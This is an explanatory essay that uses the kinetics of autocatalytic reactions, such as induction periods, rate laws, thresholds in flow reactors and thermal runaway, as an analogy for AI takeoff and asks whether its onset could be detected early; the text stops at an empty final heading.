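# Autocatalytic reactions as a model for AI takeoff, and whether the onset can be seen in advance

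## What is an autocatalytic reaction?

An autocatalytic reaction is a chemical reaction that makes its own catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up. The reaction therefore gets faster until it runs short of raw material. A plot of the amount of product over time is usually S-shaped, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help build better AI systems form a similar kind of loop, and autocatalytic reactions are a well-studied example of how such loops behave.

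### Two reactions and what an observer sees

In a common classroom example, the demonstrator adds oxalic and sulfuric acid to a purple solution of potassium permanganate. Purdue University's *22.2 Reduction of Permanganate* describes a version in which the mixture turns burgundy in about two and a half minutes, passes from red through orange and amber to yellow over four minutes, and is colourless twelve minutes after the start. By then the permanganate has become manganese(II), a nearly colourless ion, and the oxalic acid has become carbon dioxide and water.

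Manganese(II) is also the catalyst. *Autocatalysis*, a teaching film from Chemistry Comes Alive!, compares two beakers, one with a few added crystals of manganese(II) sulfate. That beaker reacts quickly from the beginning. The other is slow at first and speeds up once the reaction has produced some manganese(II).

Launer (1932), in *The Kinetics of the Reaction Between Potassium Permanganate and Oxalic Acid*, ran the reaction in a closed vessel and tracked it by the pressure of the carbon dioxide, since gas is easier to measure than colour. With no manganese(II) added, the pressure rose by 0.5 cm of water in the first minute. After 3 minutes 40 seconds it was 3.0 cm, about 5% of the final value of 60.2 cm. It then reached 11.1 cm at 5:20, 20.6 cm at 6:05 and 34.8 cm at 6:55. At its fastest it rose by nearly 18 cm a minute, about 35 times the rate in the first minute. Soon afterwards the colour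 changed abruptly and the rise slowed sharply. Over the next 18 minutes the pressure went only from 39.4 to 42.4 cm. Launer attributed the slowdown to a different and slower step, the reduction of manganese(III) to manganese(II), being the only one left.

Ester hydrolysis is perhaps the best-known autocatalytic reaction (Andersen, Flamm and colleagues, *Defining Autocatalysis in Chemical Reaction Networks*, 2021). An ester is a compound of an acid and an alcohol. In hydrolysis, water splits it back into the two, and the released acid speeds up further splitting. The reaction can be very slow to start. In *Dual-Regime Reaction Kinetics of the Autocatalytic Hydrolyses of Aqueous Alkyl Lactates*, Brauer, Mastalski and colleagues stored mixtures of water and the ester methyl lactate for up to 380 days. At 40 °C, every sample had begun to react within a week. At 1.5 °C, the most concentrated sample,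 80% lactate by weight, showed no sign of reaction until day 160.

Chemists call this opening stretch the induction period. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's glossary entry *induction period* defines it as the slow first phase of a reaction that later accelerates, which includes reactions whose delay has causes other than autocatalysis. A slow start followed by rapid acceleration is therefore weak evidence of autocatalysis. The two beakers are better evidence because the experimenter added the product and the reaction sped up.

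### Rate laws, and Ostwald's word

The idea that a reaction has a measurable speed is younger than the idea of a catalyst. Ostwald (1909), in *On Catalysis*, his Nobel lecture, credited it to the amateur scientist Wilhelmy, who had studied how dilute acid splits cane sugar. Wilhelmy defined the rate of reaction as the amount converted per unit of time. He found the rate proportional to the sugar still unsplit and, approximately, to the concentration of the acid:

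rate = k × [sugar] × [acid]

The square brackets stand for concentrations. An equation like this, which gives the speed of a reaction from the concentrations present, is called a rate law. The rate constant k is fixed for a given reaction at a given temperature. The acid is a catalyst, so its concentration does not change. The reaction is therefore fastest at the start and slows as the sugar is used up.

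A reaction behaves differently if it makes the acid that catalyses it. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald introduced the word "autocatalysis" in 1890. According to Pekař's *Another rate view on autocatalytic reactions*, Ostwald's example was hydroxyvaleric acid, which turns into a ring-shaped compound called a lactone. Hydrogen ions from the hydroxyvaleric acid catalyse the change, so their concentration fell as the acid was consumed. In present usage, as in IUPAC's *autocatalytic reaction*, the catalyst is a product or an intermediate of the reaction, and this is the sense that matters for AI.

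*Autocatalysis* (Plasson, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2011) defines the phenomenon by its rate law alone, because very different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. A substance is autocatalytic if its rate of formation contains a term proportional to some positive power of its own amount, and if that term outweighs everything else that makes or destroys the substance. Few reactions contain a single step in which one molecule turns into two of itself. In the formose reaction, which builds sugars from formaldehyde, the doubling is the net result of a cycle of several steps. Even the mechanism of the permanganate reaction is not settled. *Revising the Mechanism of the Permanganate/Oxalate Reaction* (Kovács, Gróf and colleagues, 2004) reports that the reaction can still be autocatalytic when manganese(II) is already present in large excess. Feedback through manganese(II) therefore cannot be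 the only cause, and the paper proposes a second loop through particles of manganese dioxide. By then chemists had known the reaction for more than a century and knew that it accelerates, but they had not agreed on how.

A definition by rate law is also stricter than it looks. Plasson and colleagues complain that writers outside chemistry, in economics for instance, have stretched "autocatalysis" to mean any positive feedback. Andersen and colleagues show how adding reactions together can mislead. Suppose that A breaks up into two molecules of X, and that X separately decays into waste. The two reactions add up to "X plus A gives two X plus waste", which looks autocatalytic, although X has no part in its own production. To count as autocatalytic, the system would have to produce X faster when more X is present.

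### The basic law

The simplest autocatalytic reaction is A + B → 2B, in which a molecule of B meets a molecule of A and converts it. Following Wilhelmy's pattern, the rate is proportional to both concentrations. Every A lost is a B gained, so the total of the two stays constant. Let x be the fraction of the total that is already B. The fraction still A is then 1 − x, and with the constant total absorbed into k the rate law becomes

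dx/dt = k x (1 − x)

The left side is the speed of conversion. On the right, x is the catalyst and 1 − x is the raw material. This law is called quadratic autocatalysis because the speed depends on the first power of the autocatalyst, which gives an x² term when the right side is multiplied out. In cubic autocatalysis, the catalyst factor is x² instead of x.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by x(1 − x) and integrate. The result is that the ratio of converted to unconverted material grows exponentially:

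x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the fraction converted at the start. Solving for x gives the logistic curve:

x(t) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − x₀)/x₀] e^(−kt))

Numbers make the shape plain. Take k = 1 per hour and a starting trace of one part in a thousand.

| Time (hours) | Fraction converted | Speed (share of the total per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2.3 | 1% | 1% |
| 4.7 | 10% | 9% |
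| 6.9 | 50% | 25% |
| 9.1 | 90% | 9% |
| 11.5 | 99% | 1% |

Two thirds of the time to the halfway point passes before a tenth of the material has reacted. This slow start is the induction period, and a smaller starting trace would lengthen it. The reaction is fastest at x = 1/2, where x(1 − x) is largest. This is the inflection point, where the curve stops bending upwards and begins to bend downwards, towards the plateau. A reaction that starts at or beyond the halfway point never accelerates. In Pekař's simulations that began with equal amounts of A and B, the rate fell from the start.

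The product grows exponentially during the induction period, even though it can look as if nothing is happening. In the example, x doubles about every 42 minutes from the start and never doubles faster than that. Its relative growth rate is k(1 − x), which is highest at the beginning and falls as x rises. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts as a straight line and then flattens. The onset can seem sudden because observers notice the growth only when x is large enough for their instruments, or the eye, to detect.

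Many real reactions depart from the law because they are reversible, and they level off at an equilibrium short of full conversion. *An ecological framework for the analysis of prebiotic chemical reaction networks* (2020), which compares autocatalytic cycles with animal populations on a limited food supply, includes a cycle with a reverse reaction. Weakening that reverse reaction raises the ceiling without changing the initial growth rate. Growth also does not always slow gradually. Plasson and colleagues describe networks in which the slowest step does not depend on the raw material, so growth stays exponential until the material runs out.

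### Fixed points and stability

In the basic law, dx/dt is zero when x = 0 or x = 1, so x stays at that value. A state like this, where a system stays unless something disturbs it, is called a fixed point.

The two fixed points respond differently to a small disturbance. Adding a tiny amount ε of product to pure A gives a reaction speed of very nearly kε. The disturbance therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the mixture moves away from x = 0 for good, so 0 is an unstable fixed point. If a tiny fraction ε of B is swapped for fresh A after complete conversion, that A disappears at a rate of about kε and the mixture returns to x = 1, which is stable. The slope of the right-hand side, k(1 − 2x), gives the same answer, since it is positive at 0, where disturbances grow, and negative at 1, where they shrink.

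So the basic rate law has no threshold. Any trace of product leads to full conversion, and its size affects only when that happens. Some other rate laws have two stable states under the same conditions, which chemists call bistability. With these laws, a small enough trace dies out.

Taken literally, the law also implies that a perfectly pure ester would keep for ever. It does not, because water splits a little of it without help from the product. One of the rate laws that Brauer and colleagues fitted to their vials allows for this with an extra constant. Leaving out the reverse reaction and treating the water as constant, it has the form

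dx/dt = (k₁ + k₂x)(1 − x)

where k₁ stands for the uncatalysed route and k₂ for the autocatalytic one. Zero is then no longer a fixed point. The reaction starts itself, slowly, and the second term takes over once enough acid has collected.

### Machines that design machines

An AI system's capability is the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. Capability has no single unit like Launer's centimetres of water, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as test scores or the length of the tasks a system can finish. AI research and development is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, using people, computing power and data. Takeoff is a period in which AI capability grows much faster than before because AI is improving AI. The cause is part of the definition, so rapid growth that happens because companies have bought more computers is not takeoff in this sense, just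 as heating a reaction to speed it up does not make it autocatalytic.

The argument that takeoff could happen goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

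In chemical terms, Good argued that the product catalyses its own formation. He gave the direction of the feedback but not the rate law. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better machines may only keep progress going at its old pace. Good also began with a machine already beyond every human, whereas an autocatalytic reaction begins with a trace of product. The closer parallel would be weak AI systems that help a little while human researchers do most of the work, much as the uncatalysed route accounts for most of the ester's reaction in the first weeks. It is less obvious what would correspond to the raw material, the 1 − x whose depletion eventually stops the reaction. It could be computing power, data, or the stock of improvements still left to find.

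Does AI progress follow a law of this kind, in which the rate of growth depends on its own output? If so, could anyone taking measurements during the induction period tell that an acceleration was coming, or would the readings look like those from the vial at 1.5 °C?

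## What sets the length of the slow phase?

The speed of the uncatalysed route and the strength of the feedback both affect the length of the slow phase, but to very different degrees.

### The two-step scheme

Watzky and Finke (1997), in *Transition-Metal Nanocluster Formation Kinetic and Mechanistic Studies*, worked out the usual model for this while studying how a dissolved iridium compound turns into tiny clusters of metal under hydrogen gas. A typical cluster had about 300 atoms. They proposed two steps:

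A → B

A + B → 2B

Here A is the dissolved compound and B is metal on the surface of a cluster. The first step is nucleation, in which new clusters form slowly throughout the reaction. In the second step, existing clusters grow autocatalytically.

Such small clusters are hard to count, so Watzky and Finke measured them by their effect on another reaction. The metal catalyses the reaction of hydrogen with cyclohexene, a liquid hydrocarbon, so the hydrogen pressure falls faster as more metal forms. About 1,400 molecules of cyclohexene react for every iridium atom converted, according to Finney (2009), in *Mechanistic Studies of Nanocluster Nucleation, Growth, and Agglomeration*, a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory. The pressure readings gave S-shaped curves, and Watzky and Finke fitted them with the exact solution of the two-step scheme, adjusting one rate constant for each step. They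 checked the result by using gas chromatography to follow a by-product that the iridium compound releases as it turns into metal, and got the same two constants within experimental error. Finney reports more than 700 runs, with fits that were generally good to excellent.

In terms of the fraction converted, x, the scheme is

dx/dt = (k₀ + kx)(1 − x)

This is the equation for the ester in the previous section with its constants renamed. The uncatalysed step has the constant k₀. The feedback constant k is the rate constant of the second step multiplied by the starting concentration of A, so a more concentrated solution has stronger feedback. Starting from x = 0, integration gives

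(k₀ + kx)/(1 − x) = k₀ e^((k + k₀)t)

The reaction is fastest when x = (k − k₀)/2k, which is just under one half if k₀ is small. At that value of x the left side equals k, so the time of fastest reaction is

t = ln(k/k₀)/(k + k₀)

If k₀ is larger than k, the formula gives a negative time, which means the reaction is fastest at the start and has no slow phase.

With k = 1 per hour and k₀ = 0.0001 per hour, the reaction is 1% complete at 4.6 hours, 10% at 7.0, 50% at 9.2 and 90% at 11.4. Changing the constants moves the halfway point as follows.

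| k₀ (per hour) | k (per hour) | Hours to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 13.8 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 5.0 |

Making the uncatalysed step a hundred times slower lengthens the wait for the halfway point by only half, while doubling the feedback constant nearly halves the wait. The rate constant of the uncatalysed step, k₀, sets only the size of the first trace of product, and exponential growth makes up for a trace ten times smaller in 2.3 hours. The feedback constant sets the pace of all the growth that follows. If AI progress obeyed this law, a forecaster would need to know the strength of AI's contribution to research much more precisely than the pace of research without it.

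The weak dependence on k₀ is fortunate, because k₀ is often the harder constant to determine. Finney notes that it varied by a factor of more than 1,000 when the metal nucleated on solid surfaces. In the example above, a 1,000-fold error in k₀ would move the halfway point by 6.9 hours.

Proteins show a similar pattern. In Alzheimer's disease, a small protein called Aβ42 assembles into threads called amyloid fibrils, which grow from their ends and catalyse the formation of new fibrils on their surfaces. Arosio, Knowles and Linse (2015), in *On the lag phase in amyloid fibril formation*, used experimental rate constants to calculate how the length of the slow phase depends on the speed of each step. Making the uncatalysed formation of fibrils ten times faster halved the slow phase, and making it ten times slower doubled it. Changing how fast fibrils lengthen had a much larger effect.

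All this assumes so many molecules that chance averages out. Bednarek and Jędrak (2024), in *Exact analytical solution of the Chemical Master Equation for the Finke-Watkzy model*, solved the two-step scheme for small numbers of molecules, where each reaction is a separate random event. If there is no B at the start, nothing can happen until one molecule of A converts on its own, and the average wait is inversely proportional to k₀. With 100 molecules and the constants in the table's first row, the wait averages 100 hours and varies widely between runs. After the first B forms, the reaction reaches the halfway point in only about five more hours. Here, a hundredfold cut in k₀ would make the wait a hundred times longer, and the flask would contain no product to detect during that time. Bednarek and Jędrak found that starting with even a single molecule of B removes most of the difference from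 the ordinary equation.

### Where the slow phase ends

With large numbers of molecules, and while x is small, the solution is close to

x = (k₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)

After the first hour or two in the example, this is the same exponential growth as under the basic law. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, with no kink at 4.6 hours, 7.0 hours or anywhere else until the raw material begins to run short. The quadratic law therefore has no threshold at the end of its induction period, although reactors with a steady inflow and outflow can have real thresholds for a different reason. The apparent onset in the example varies with the instrument as follows.

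| Smallest fraction the instrument detects | Apparent onset (hours) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.7 |

Chemists have tested this on amyloid fibrils, which they usually track with thioflavin T, a dye that glows when it binds to them. In one sample that Arosio and colleagues discuss, a tenth of a millilitre in volume, the dye showed a slow phase of 33 minutes. From the measured rate constants, they calculated that the first nucleus, the smallest clump that is more likely to grow than to fall apart, appears in that sample after about 3 millionths of a second. By the end of the slow phase, some 600 million nuclei have formed without help from existing fibrils. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes after the first nucleus forms, though some researchers had taken such delays to be the wait for the first nuclei.

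A more sensitive method can detect the early fibrils. The experimenter takes a small sample from the mixture, filters out any fibrils and adds them to fresh protein. The more fibrils there are, the sooner the fresh protein reacts, so the experimenter can estimate their number by comparing the timing with that for known amounts. The method in effect uses the autocatalytic reaction as an amplifier, and it is at least 100 times as sensitive as the dye alone. It detected fibrils within minutes of the start, and their concentration rose almost exponentially throughout the apparently quiet phase.

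Nothing marks the end of the slow phase, so researchers choose a convention. Arosio and colleagues describe two. One is the time at which the signal reaches a fixed share of its final rise, such as 10%. The other is the time at which a tangent drawn at the steepest point of the curve meets the baseline. *Anion Binding and Aggregation of N‑Terminal α‑Synuclein Peptides* uses a third, the moment of greatest acceleration. For the worked example these give 7.0, 7.2 and 7.9 hours, so the choice hardly matters for describing a finished experiment, but it matters more for giving a warning. The first convention requires the final level, the second requires the steepest point, and the third can be applied only once the acceleration has begun to fall, when 21% of the material has already been converted.

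A good fit to the whole curve does not show what caused the delay either. In *Particle Size Is a Primary Determinant for Sigmoidal Kinetics of Nanoparticle Formation*, Martin (2020) simulated a single sphere whose radius grew at a constant speed until it filled a box. The two-step equation fitted the resulting S-shaped curve well, but doubling the growth speed doubled both fitted constants, including the one that should describe only nucleation.

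In another simulation, five particles appeared one after another, and Martin delayed the first by 15 time steps without changing anything else. The fitted nucleation constant fell by a factor of more than 300, while the feedback constant barely changed. With the two pairs of fitted constants, the formula for the time of fastest reaction gives times 14.9 steps apart, almost exactly the delay Martin had added, so the fit had represented a period in which nothing happened as a very slow nucleation step.

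Watzky and Finke considered particle size as an explanation and rejected it. Martin's simulations suggest that a good fit is not enough reason to reject it. The simulations do not rule out feedback, because a sphere growing at its surface gains volume at a rate proportional to the two-thirds power of its current volume, which meets Plasson and colleagues' definition of autocatalysis. Even with the complete curve, the fit does not identify the rate law.

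### A stronger dependence on the product

In cubic autocatalysis, two molecules of product take part in making a third. Kerr, Thomson and Smith (2019), in *Mathematical modelling of the vitamin C clock reaction*, write it as P + 2B → 3B, where P is the raw material. With the rate constant set to 1 and no uncatalysed step, the law is

dx/dt = x²(1 − x)

The time from a starting fraction x₀ to the halfway point is

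t = 1/x₀ − 2 + ln[(1 − x₀)/x₀]

For the quadratic law with k = 1, the time is the logarithm alone. The extra term 1/x₀ makes the time much longer when the starting amount is small.

| Starting fraction | Rate law | Hours to 10% | Hours to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Quadratic | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 1% | Cubic | 92 | 103 |
| 0.1% | Quadratic | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | Cubic | 995 | 1,005 |

Starting with a tenth as much product delays the quadratic reaction by 2.3 hours and the cubic one by about 900. If the true starting fraction is 0.11% instead of an estimated 0.10%, the quadratic reaction reaches halfway about six minutes sooner and the cubic one 91 hours sooner. Adding an uncatalysed step does not remove the sensitivity. Starting from zero with k₀ = 0.0001, the cubic reaction takes about 160 hours to reach halfway, and with k₀ a hundred times smaller it takes about 1,576. The same reduction in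 k₀ lengthens the quadratic reaction's time from 9.2 hours to 13.8.

This happens because the relative growth rate, x(1 − x), now rises with x. Starting from 0.1%, the first doubling takes about 500 hours, the second 250 and the third 125. The first doubling takes up half of the total wait, so changing the starting amount changes the largest part of it.

This also explains the sharper bend in the curve. The main rise, from 10% to 90%, takes about 13 hours, compared with 4.4 under the quadratic law. It looks sudden because it follows a wait of 1,000 hours, 99% of which passes before 10% of the material has reacted. An observer whose instrument detects 10% would have ten hours' notice of the halfway point, or 103 hours if it could detect 1%.

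On a logarithmic scale, the cubic curve bends upwards from the beginning, while the quadratic one is straight. An instrument sensitive enough to measure the product between 0.1% and 0.4% would show the cubic reaction's doubling time halve, long before anything was visible to the eye. For AI, the corresponding sign would be a growth rate that is itself rising, rather than just high.

A second feedback loop can also make the onset more sudden. Finney describes a platinum compound that showed no measurable reaction for between half an hour and three hours, then started abruptly. The two-step scheme could not reproduce this. Besson, Finney and Finke (2005), in *A mechanism for transition metal nanoparticle self assembly*, added two steps in which clusters clump into larger pieces of metal. The second of these is autocatalytic, and they identified having two autocatalytic steps as the key to the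 sudden start. The longer scheme fits the curves very closely but barely constrains the rate of the first step, nucleation. Finney estimates that even 500 to 1,000 readings leave the nucleation constant uncertain by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

### Clock reactions

Some delays do end in an abrupt change. In the 1880s, Hans Landolt studied mixtures of sulfite and iodate that stay colourless for a repeatable time and then, if they contain starch, suddenly turn dark blue. The colour comes from iodine, which the reaction makes from the beginning. Chemists call the sulfite a scavenger because it removes the iodine as fast as it forms. Iodine can build up only when the sulfite has gone.

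*What is and what isn't a clock reaction?* (Lente, Bazsa and Fábián, 2007) proposes keeping the name "clock reaction" for cases like this, where a limiting ingredient runs out. Others use it more widely. *Classification of Clock Reactions* (Horváth and Nagypál, 2015) divides clock reactions into three groups, one of them for reactions driven by autocatalysis.

Kerr and colleagues studied a version with household chemicals and no autocatalysis. Hydrogen peroxide slowly turns iodide into iodine, and vitamin C quickly turns the iodine back. With plenty of peroxide, the vitamin C disappears at a nearly constant rate, so the time of the colour change is simply the amount to be removed divided by the rate of removal:

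t = (c₀ − b₀)/(k_s m₀²)

Here c₀ is the starting concentration of vitamin C, b₀ that of iodine, m₀ the total concentration of iodine atoms in any form, and k_s the rate constant of the slow reaction. Doubling the vitamin C should double the wait, and doubling the iodine should cut it to about a quarter.

Kerr and colleagues tested the formula with a stopwatch and kitchen measures. Quadrupling the vitamin C lengthened the delay from 44 and 48 seconds in two runs to 211 and 244. Raising the iodine nearly fourfold shortened it from 427 and 496 seconds to 20 and 23. With the best-fitting constant, the formula gives about 121 seconds for the mixture common to both series, close to the measured 117 and 122. It fits less well at the highest iodine concentration, where it gives about 31 seconds compared with the measured 20 and 23.

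The concentration of vitamin C, the scavenger, falls in a straight line towards zero from early in the reaction, so two readings of it would be enough to predict the time of the colour change. Measuring the iodine would give hardly any warning, because its concentration stays very low until the vitamin C is nearly gone. In an autocatalytic reaction, the thing to measure is the product instead.

The prediction still depends on knowing the rate law. Alsaleh, Smith and Jabbari (2025), in *Mathematical modelling of the vitamin C clock reaction*, extended the model to mixtures with less peroxide, in which the peroxide also runs down and the vitamin C disappears more and more slowly. If a mixture starts with twice as much peroxide as vitamin C and no free iodine, a straight line through the first readings predicts the change to blue 28% too early. If it starts with less peroxide than vitamin C,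 the line still predicts a time, but the peroxide runs out before the vitamin C does and the mixture never turns blue.

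## When does autocatalysis have a true threshold?

The basic rate law has no threshold in a closed flask, because nothing removes the autocatalyst. At a fixed temperature, a well-mixed solution normally has one equilibrium for a given set of ingredients, so every run ends in the same state. A closed mixture can seem to have two resting states before it reaches equilibrium. *An amplified Oregonator model simulating alternative excitabilities, transitions in types of oscillations* (1986), a simulation of an oscillating reaction, produced a bistability that lasted more than two hours and then disappeared. *Development of oscillations in closed systems* (1990) notes that oscillations in closed systems are temporary too.

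A lasting threshold needs a steady loss that the feedback has to overcome. Chemists can create this loss with a stirred flow reactor, in which a pump feeds fresh raw material into a vessel while an equal volume of mixture flows out, taking some of the autocatalyst with it. The average time a molecule spends in the vessel, called the residence time (τ), is the vessel's volume divided by the flow rate, so slowing the pump lengthens it. Whether AI research has a comparable loss is a separate question.

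### The quadratic law with outflow

Suppose the feed contains only A, and let x again be the fraction that is B. Outflow removes B at the rate x/τ:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x) − x/τ

While x is small, it grows at the relative rate k − 1/τ. If kτ is less than 1, the outflow removes B faster than the reaction makes it, and any trace dies out. If kτ is greater than 1, a trace grows until x reaches 1 − 1/(kτ).

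The product kτ is the number of new B molecules that one B makes before it leaves, when nearly everything around it is A. It is like the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, which is the number of people a typical infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. A disease can spread if that number exceeds 1. *Autocatalysis and Boundary Stability in Chemical Reaction Systems* (Johnston and Jarne Cupons, 2026) extends the method for calculating this number to networks of many reactions, with autocatalysis taking the place of new infections. The calculation combines how fast the substances multiply with how long they remain in the system, and for this reactor it gives kτ.

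With k = 1 per hour, the reactor behaves as follows.

| Residence time (hours) | Final fraction converted | Early behaviour of a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Halves every 42 minutes |
| 1.1 | 9% | Doubles every 7.6 hours |
| 1.25 | 20% | Doubles every 3.5 hours |
| 2 | 50% | Doubles every 1.4 hours |
| 10 | 90% | Doubles every 46 minutes |

This is a true threshold, but without bistability. Just above it, the autocatalyst grows slowly and settles at a low concentration. If the operator speeds the pump up again, the reactor returns through the same states. *Stochastic properties of systems controlled by autocatalytic reactions II* describes a similar case, in which the autocatalyst decays instead of flowing out. In that case, there are two stationary states above a critical concentration of raw material, but only one is stable.

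With very few molecules, crossing the threshold does not guarantee growth. A single B may leave before it has made a copy. The probability that it and all its descendants disappear is 1/(kτ), so at kτ = 2 half of all introductions of a single B fail.

With an uncatalysed step, conversion rises steeply but continuously, so there is no exact threshold. If A also turns into B on its own at k₀ = 0.0001 per hour, the reactor always contains some B. The steady-state fraction of B is 0.01% for a residence time of half an hour, 1% for one hour and 50% for two hours, a 5,000-fold increase overall.

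### The cubic law with outflow

In the 1980s the British chemists Peter Gray and Stephen Scott studied cubic autocatalysis in such a reactor. Pigreads' *Gray & Scott 1982*, an entry in the documentation of a simulation program, lists their scheme, which has a further step in which the autocatalyst decays into an inert product. Without the decay, and in the notation used so far, the law is

dx/dt = kx²(1 − x) − x/τ

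Here k is the rate constant multiplied by the square of the feed concentration. Each B now makes kx(1 − x) copies per hour, a number that depends on how much B is already present. Near x = 0 it is close to zero, so the outflow wins and a small enough trace dies out at any flow rate. The copying rate is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals k/4. An active state can therefore exist only if k/4 is at least 1/τ, which means that kτ must be at least 4. From there on, the law has two fixed points besides zero:

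x = [1 ± √(1 − 4/(kτ))]/2

| kτ | Unstable fixed point | Stable active state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None |
| 5 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

At kτ = 5, a reactor that starts with 27% B washes out, while one that starts with 28% B climbs to 72.4%. The starting amount therefore determines the outcome in this reactor, whereas in the closed flask it affected only the timing.

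Testing this reactor with a small trace would not reveal the active state. The slope of x² is zero at x = 0, so a vanishingly small trace has a reproduction number of zero at every residence time, even at kτ = 100.

### Ignition, extinction and hysteresis

The two fixed points in the table meet at 50% conversion when kτ = 4. Plotted against kτ, they form two branches that join there in a sideways U, and below kτ = 4 there is no active state. This meeting point is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. If the operator of an active reactor gradually speeds up the pump, conversion falls smoothly towards 50%. Just past the fold the reaction collapses, which chemists call extinction.

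The pure cubic law has no corresponding way to start, because the empty state is stable however slow the flow. An uncatalysed step provides one:

dx/dt = (k₀ + kx²)(1 − x) − x/τ

Suppose k₀ is 1% of k and the flow starts fast. As the operator slows the pump, conversion rises gradually to 11% at kτ = 5.60. There the low state merges with the unstable one, both disappear, and conversion jumps to 77%, which is called ignition. Speeding the pump up slightly does not reverse the jump. As the flow increases further, conversion declines gradually to 48% at kτ = 3.84, then drops abruptly to 4%.

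Between those two values, the state of the reactor depends on its history, which is called hysteresis. At kτ = 5, the reactor is at 7% if the operator has been slowing the pump, and at 73% if the operator has been speeding up the pump after ignition.

The range of bistability depends on the other routes from A to B. *Multiplicity for isothermal autocatalytic reactions in open systems* (Gray, Scott and Gray, 1984) showed that either an uncatalysed step or a parallel quadratic step can remove ignition, extinction and hysteresis if it is fast enough. Conversion then changes smoothly with residence time. In the equation above, this happens once k₀ reaches k/27.

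| k₀ as a share of k | Ignition at kτ = | Extinction at kτ = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50.5 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 5.60 | 3.84 |
| 4% | No jump | No jump |

Reducing k₀, the rate constant of the uncatalysed step, a hundredfold shifts the ignition point by a factor of nine but hardly changes the extinction point. A forecaster who did not know k₀ therefore could not predict where ignition would occur, although k₀ was the less important constant for the quadratic reaction in a closed flask.

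A parallel quadratic step, with rate constant q, has a similar effect. With no uncatalysed step, the empty state becomes unstable at qτ = 1. If q is a tenth of k, ignition occurs at kτ = 10 and extinction at kτ = 3.3. If q is half of k, they occur at kτ = 2 and 1.8. When q equals k, there is no jump.

Decay of the autocatalyst adds an upper limit on the residence time. Hsu and colleagues' formulas for the Gray–Scott model imply that, with a decay rate of 5% of k, active fixed points exist only for kτ between 7.6 and 52. At slower flows, the catalyst decays faster than the incoming raw material can replenish it. On the graph, these fixed points form a closed island, called an isola, that is not connected to the empty state, so changing the pump speed alone cannot start the reaction, but adding enough catalyst can.

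### A measured switch

*Autocatalytic, bistable, oscillatory networks of biologically relevant organic reactions* (Semenov, Kraft and colleagues, 2016) describes a chemical switch built from small sulfur compounds called thiols. One molecule of the thiol cysteamine sets off reactions that end with two molecules of cysteamine. In a closed vessel, the amount of product followed an S-shaped curve over time, and adding another thiol at the start removed the slow initial phase.

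They then added maleimide, which binds thiols very quickly. In the closed vessel, growth began only after the maleimide had run out, much as the vitamin C clock changes colour only after the vitamin C runs out. In a flow reactor, the pump keeps supplying maleimide, so the reaction can switch on only if it consumes maleimide faster than it arrives.

Semenov and colleagues changed the flow in steps and measured the thiols with a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a solution absorbs. The reaction switched on only when the flow was 0.0005 reactor volumes per second or less, a residence time of at least 33 minutes. Once on, it stayed on until the flow reached 0.006 volumes per second, a residence time of just under three minutes. Between these flows, a twelvefold range, the reaction could be either on or off. More maleimide in the feed lowered the flows at which the reaction switched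 on and off.

The autocatalysis in this network is quadratic, so bistability does not require a cubic law. Semenov and colleagues suggest that any quadratic autocatalytic system can become a switch if a slow uncatalysed reaction produces the autocatalyst and a fast scavenger removes it. Whether a system has two stable states therefore also depends on how the autocatalyst is lost, especially if the loss removes nearly all of a small amount but only part of a large one.

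An experimenter can also vary a condition other than the flow, such as the fuel supply. *Memory, switches, and an OR-port through bistability in chemically fueled crystals* describes a reactor in which a chemical fuel drives the formation of crystals. In the paper's model, the fuel supply rises from zero to 50 millimoles per litre per minute and then falls again, while the residence time stays at two and a half minutes. At low supply the only steady state has no crystals, at high supply the only one has crystals, and in between both are possible. Laboratory measurements supported the model at several points on the curve.

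### Heat as the feedback

A reaction can have a threshold without any chemical autocatalyst if it releases heat. Heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases heat faster. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov, not the Semenov of the thiol experiments, worked out the theory of such thermal explosions in the 1920s. Heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while heat loss through the walls rises only in proportion to the difference in temperature between the gas and the walls. In suitable units, and ignoring the consumption of fuel, the balance is

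dθ/dt = δe^θ − θ

where θ is the temperature excess over the walls and δ compares heating with cooling. A fixed point requires δ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side is never larger than 1/e, or about 0.37, which it reaches at θ = 1. For smaller δ there is a stable state with the gas slightly warmer than the walls, and an unstable one at a higher temperature. At δ = 0.37 they meet in a fold, and beyond it the temperature runs away.

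This can happen in a sealed vessel, because heat escapes through the walls even though material can't. The largest stable temperature excess over the walls is about RT²/E, where R is the gas constant, T the wall temperature in kelvins and E the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with heat. For the vapour of di-tert-butyl peroxide, E is 152 kilojoules per mole, so with walls at 420 K the limit is about 10 degrees. In one experiment below the limit, the vapour warmed by about 8 degrees and then cooled as the peroxide ran out. Above the limit, the temperature first rises to a similar value and then shoots up, so for a while a thermometer would show much the same thing in a harmless run and in one that is about to explode.

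In a flow reactor, heat can produce both folds. *Active search for Bifurcations* (2024) uses a standard model in which the controlled condition is the Damköhler number, roughly the residence time multiplied by the rate constant at a reference temperature. With the paper's constants, ignition occurs at 0.046, where conversion jumps from 13% to more than 99%. Extinction occurs only when the number falls to 0.0025.

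### The delay just past a fold

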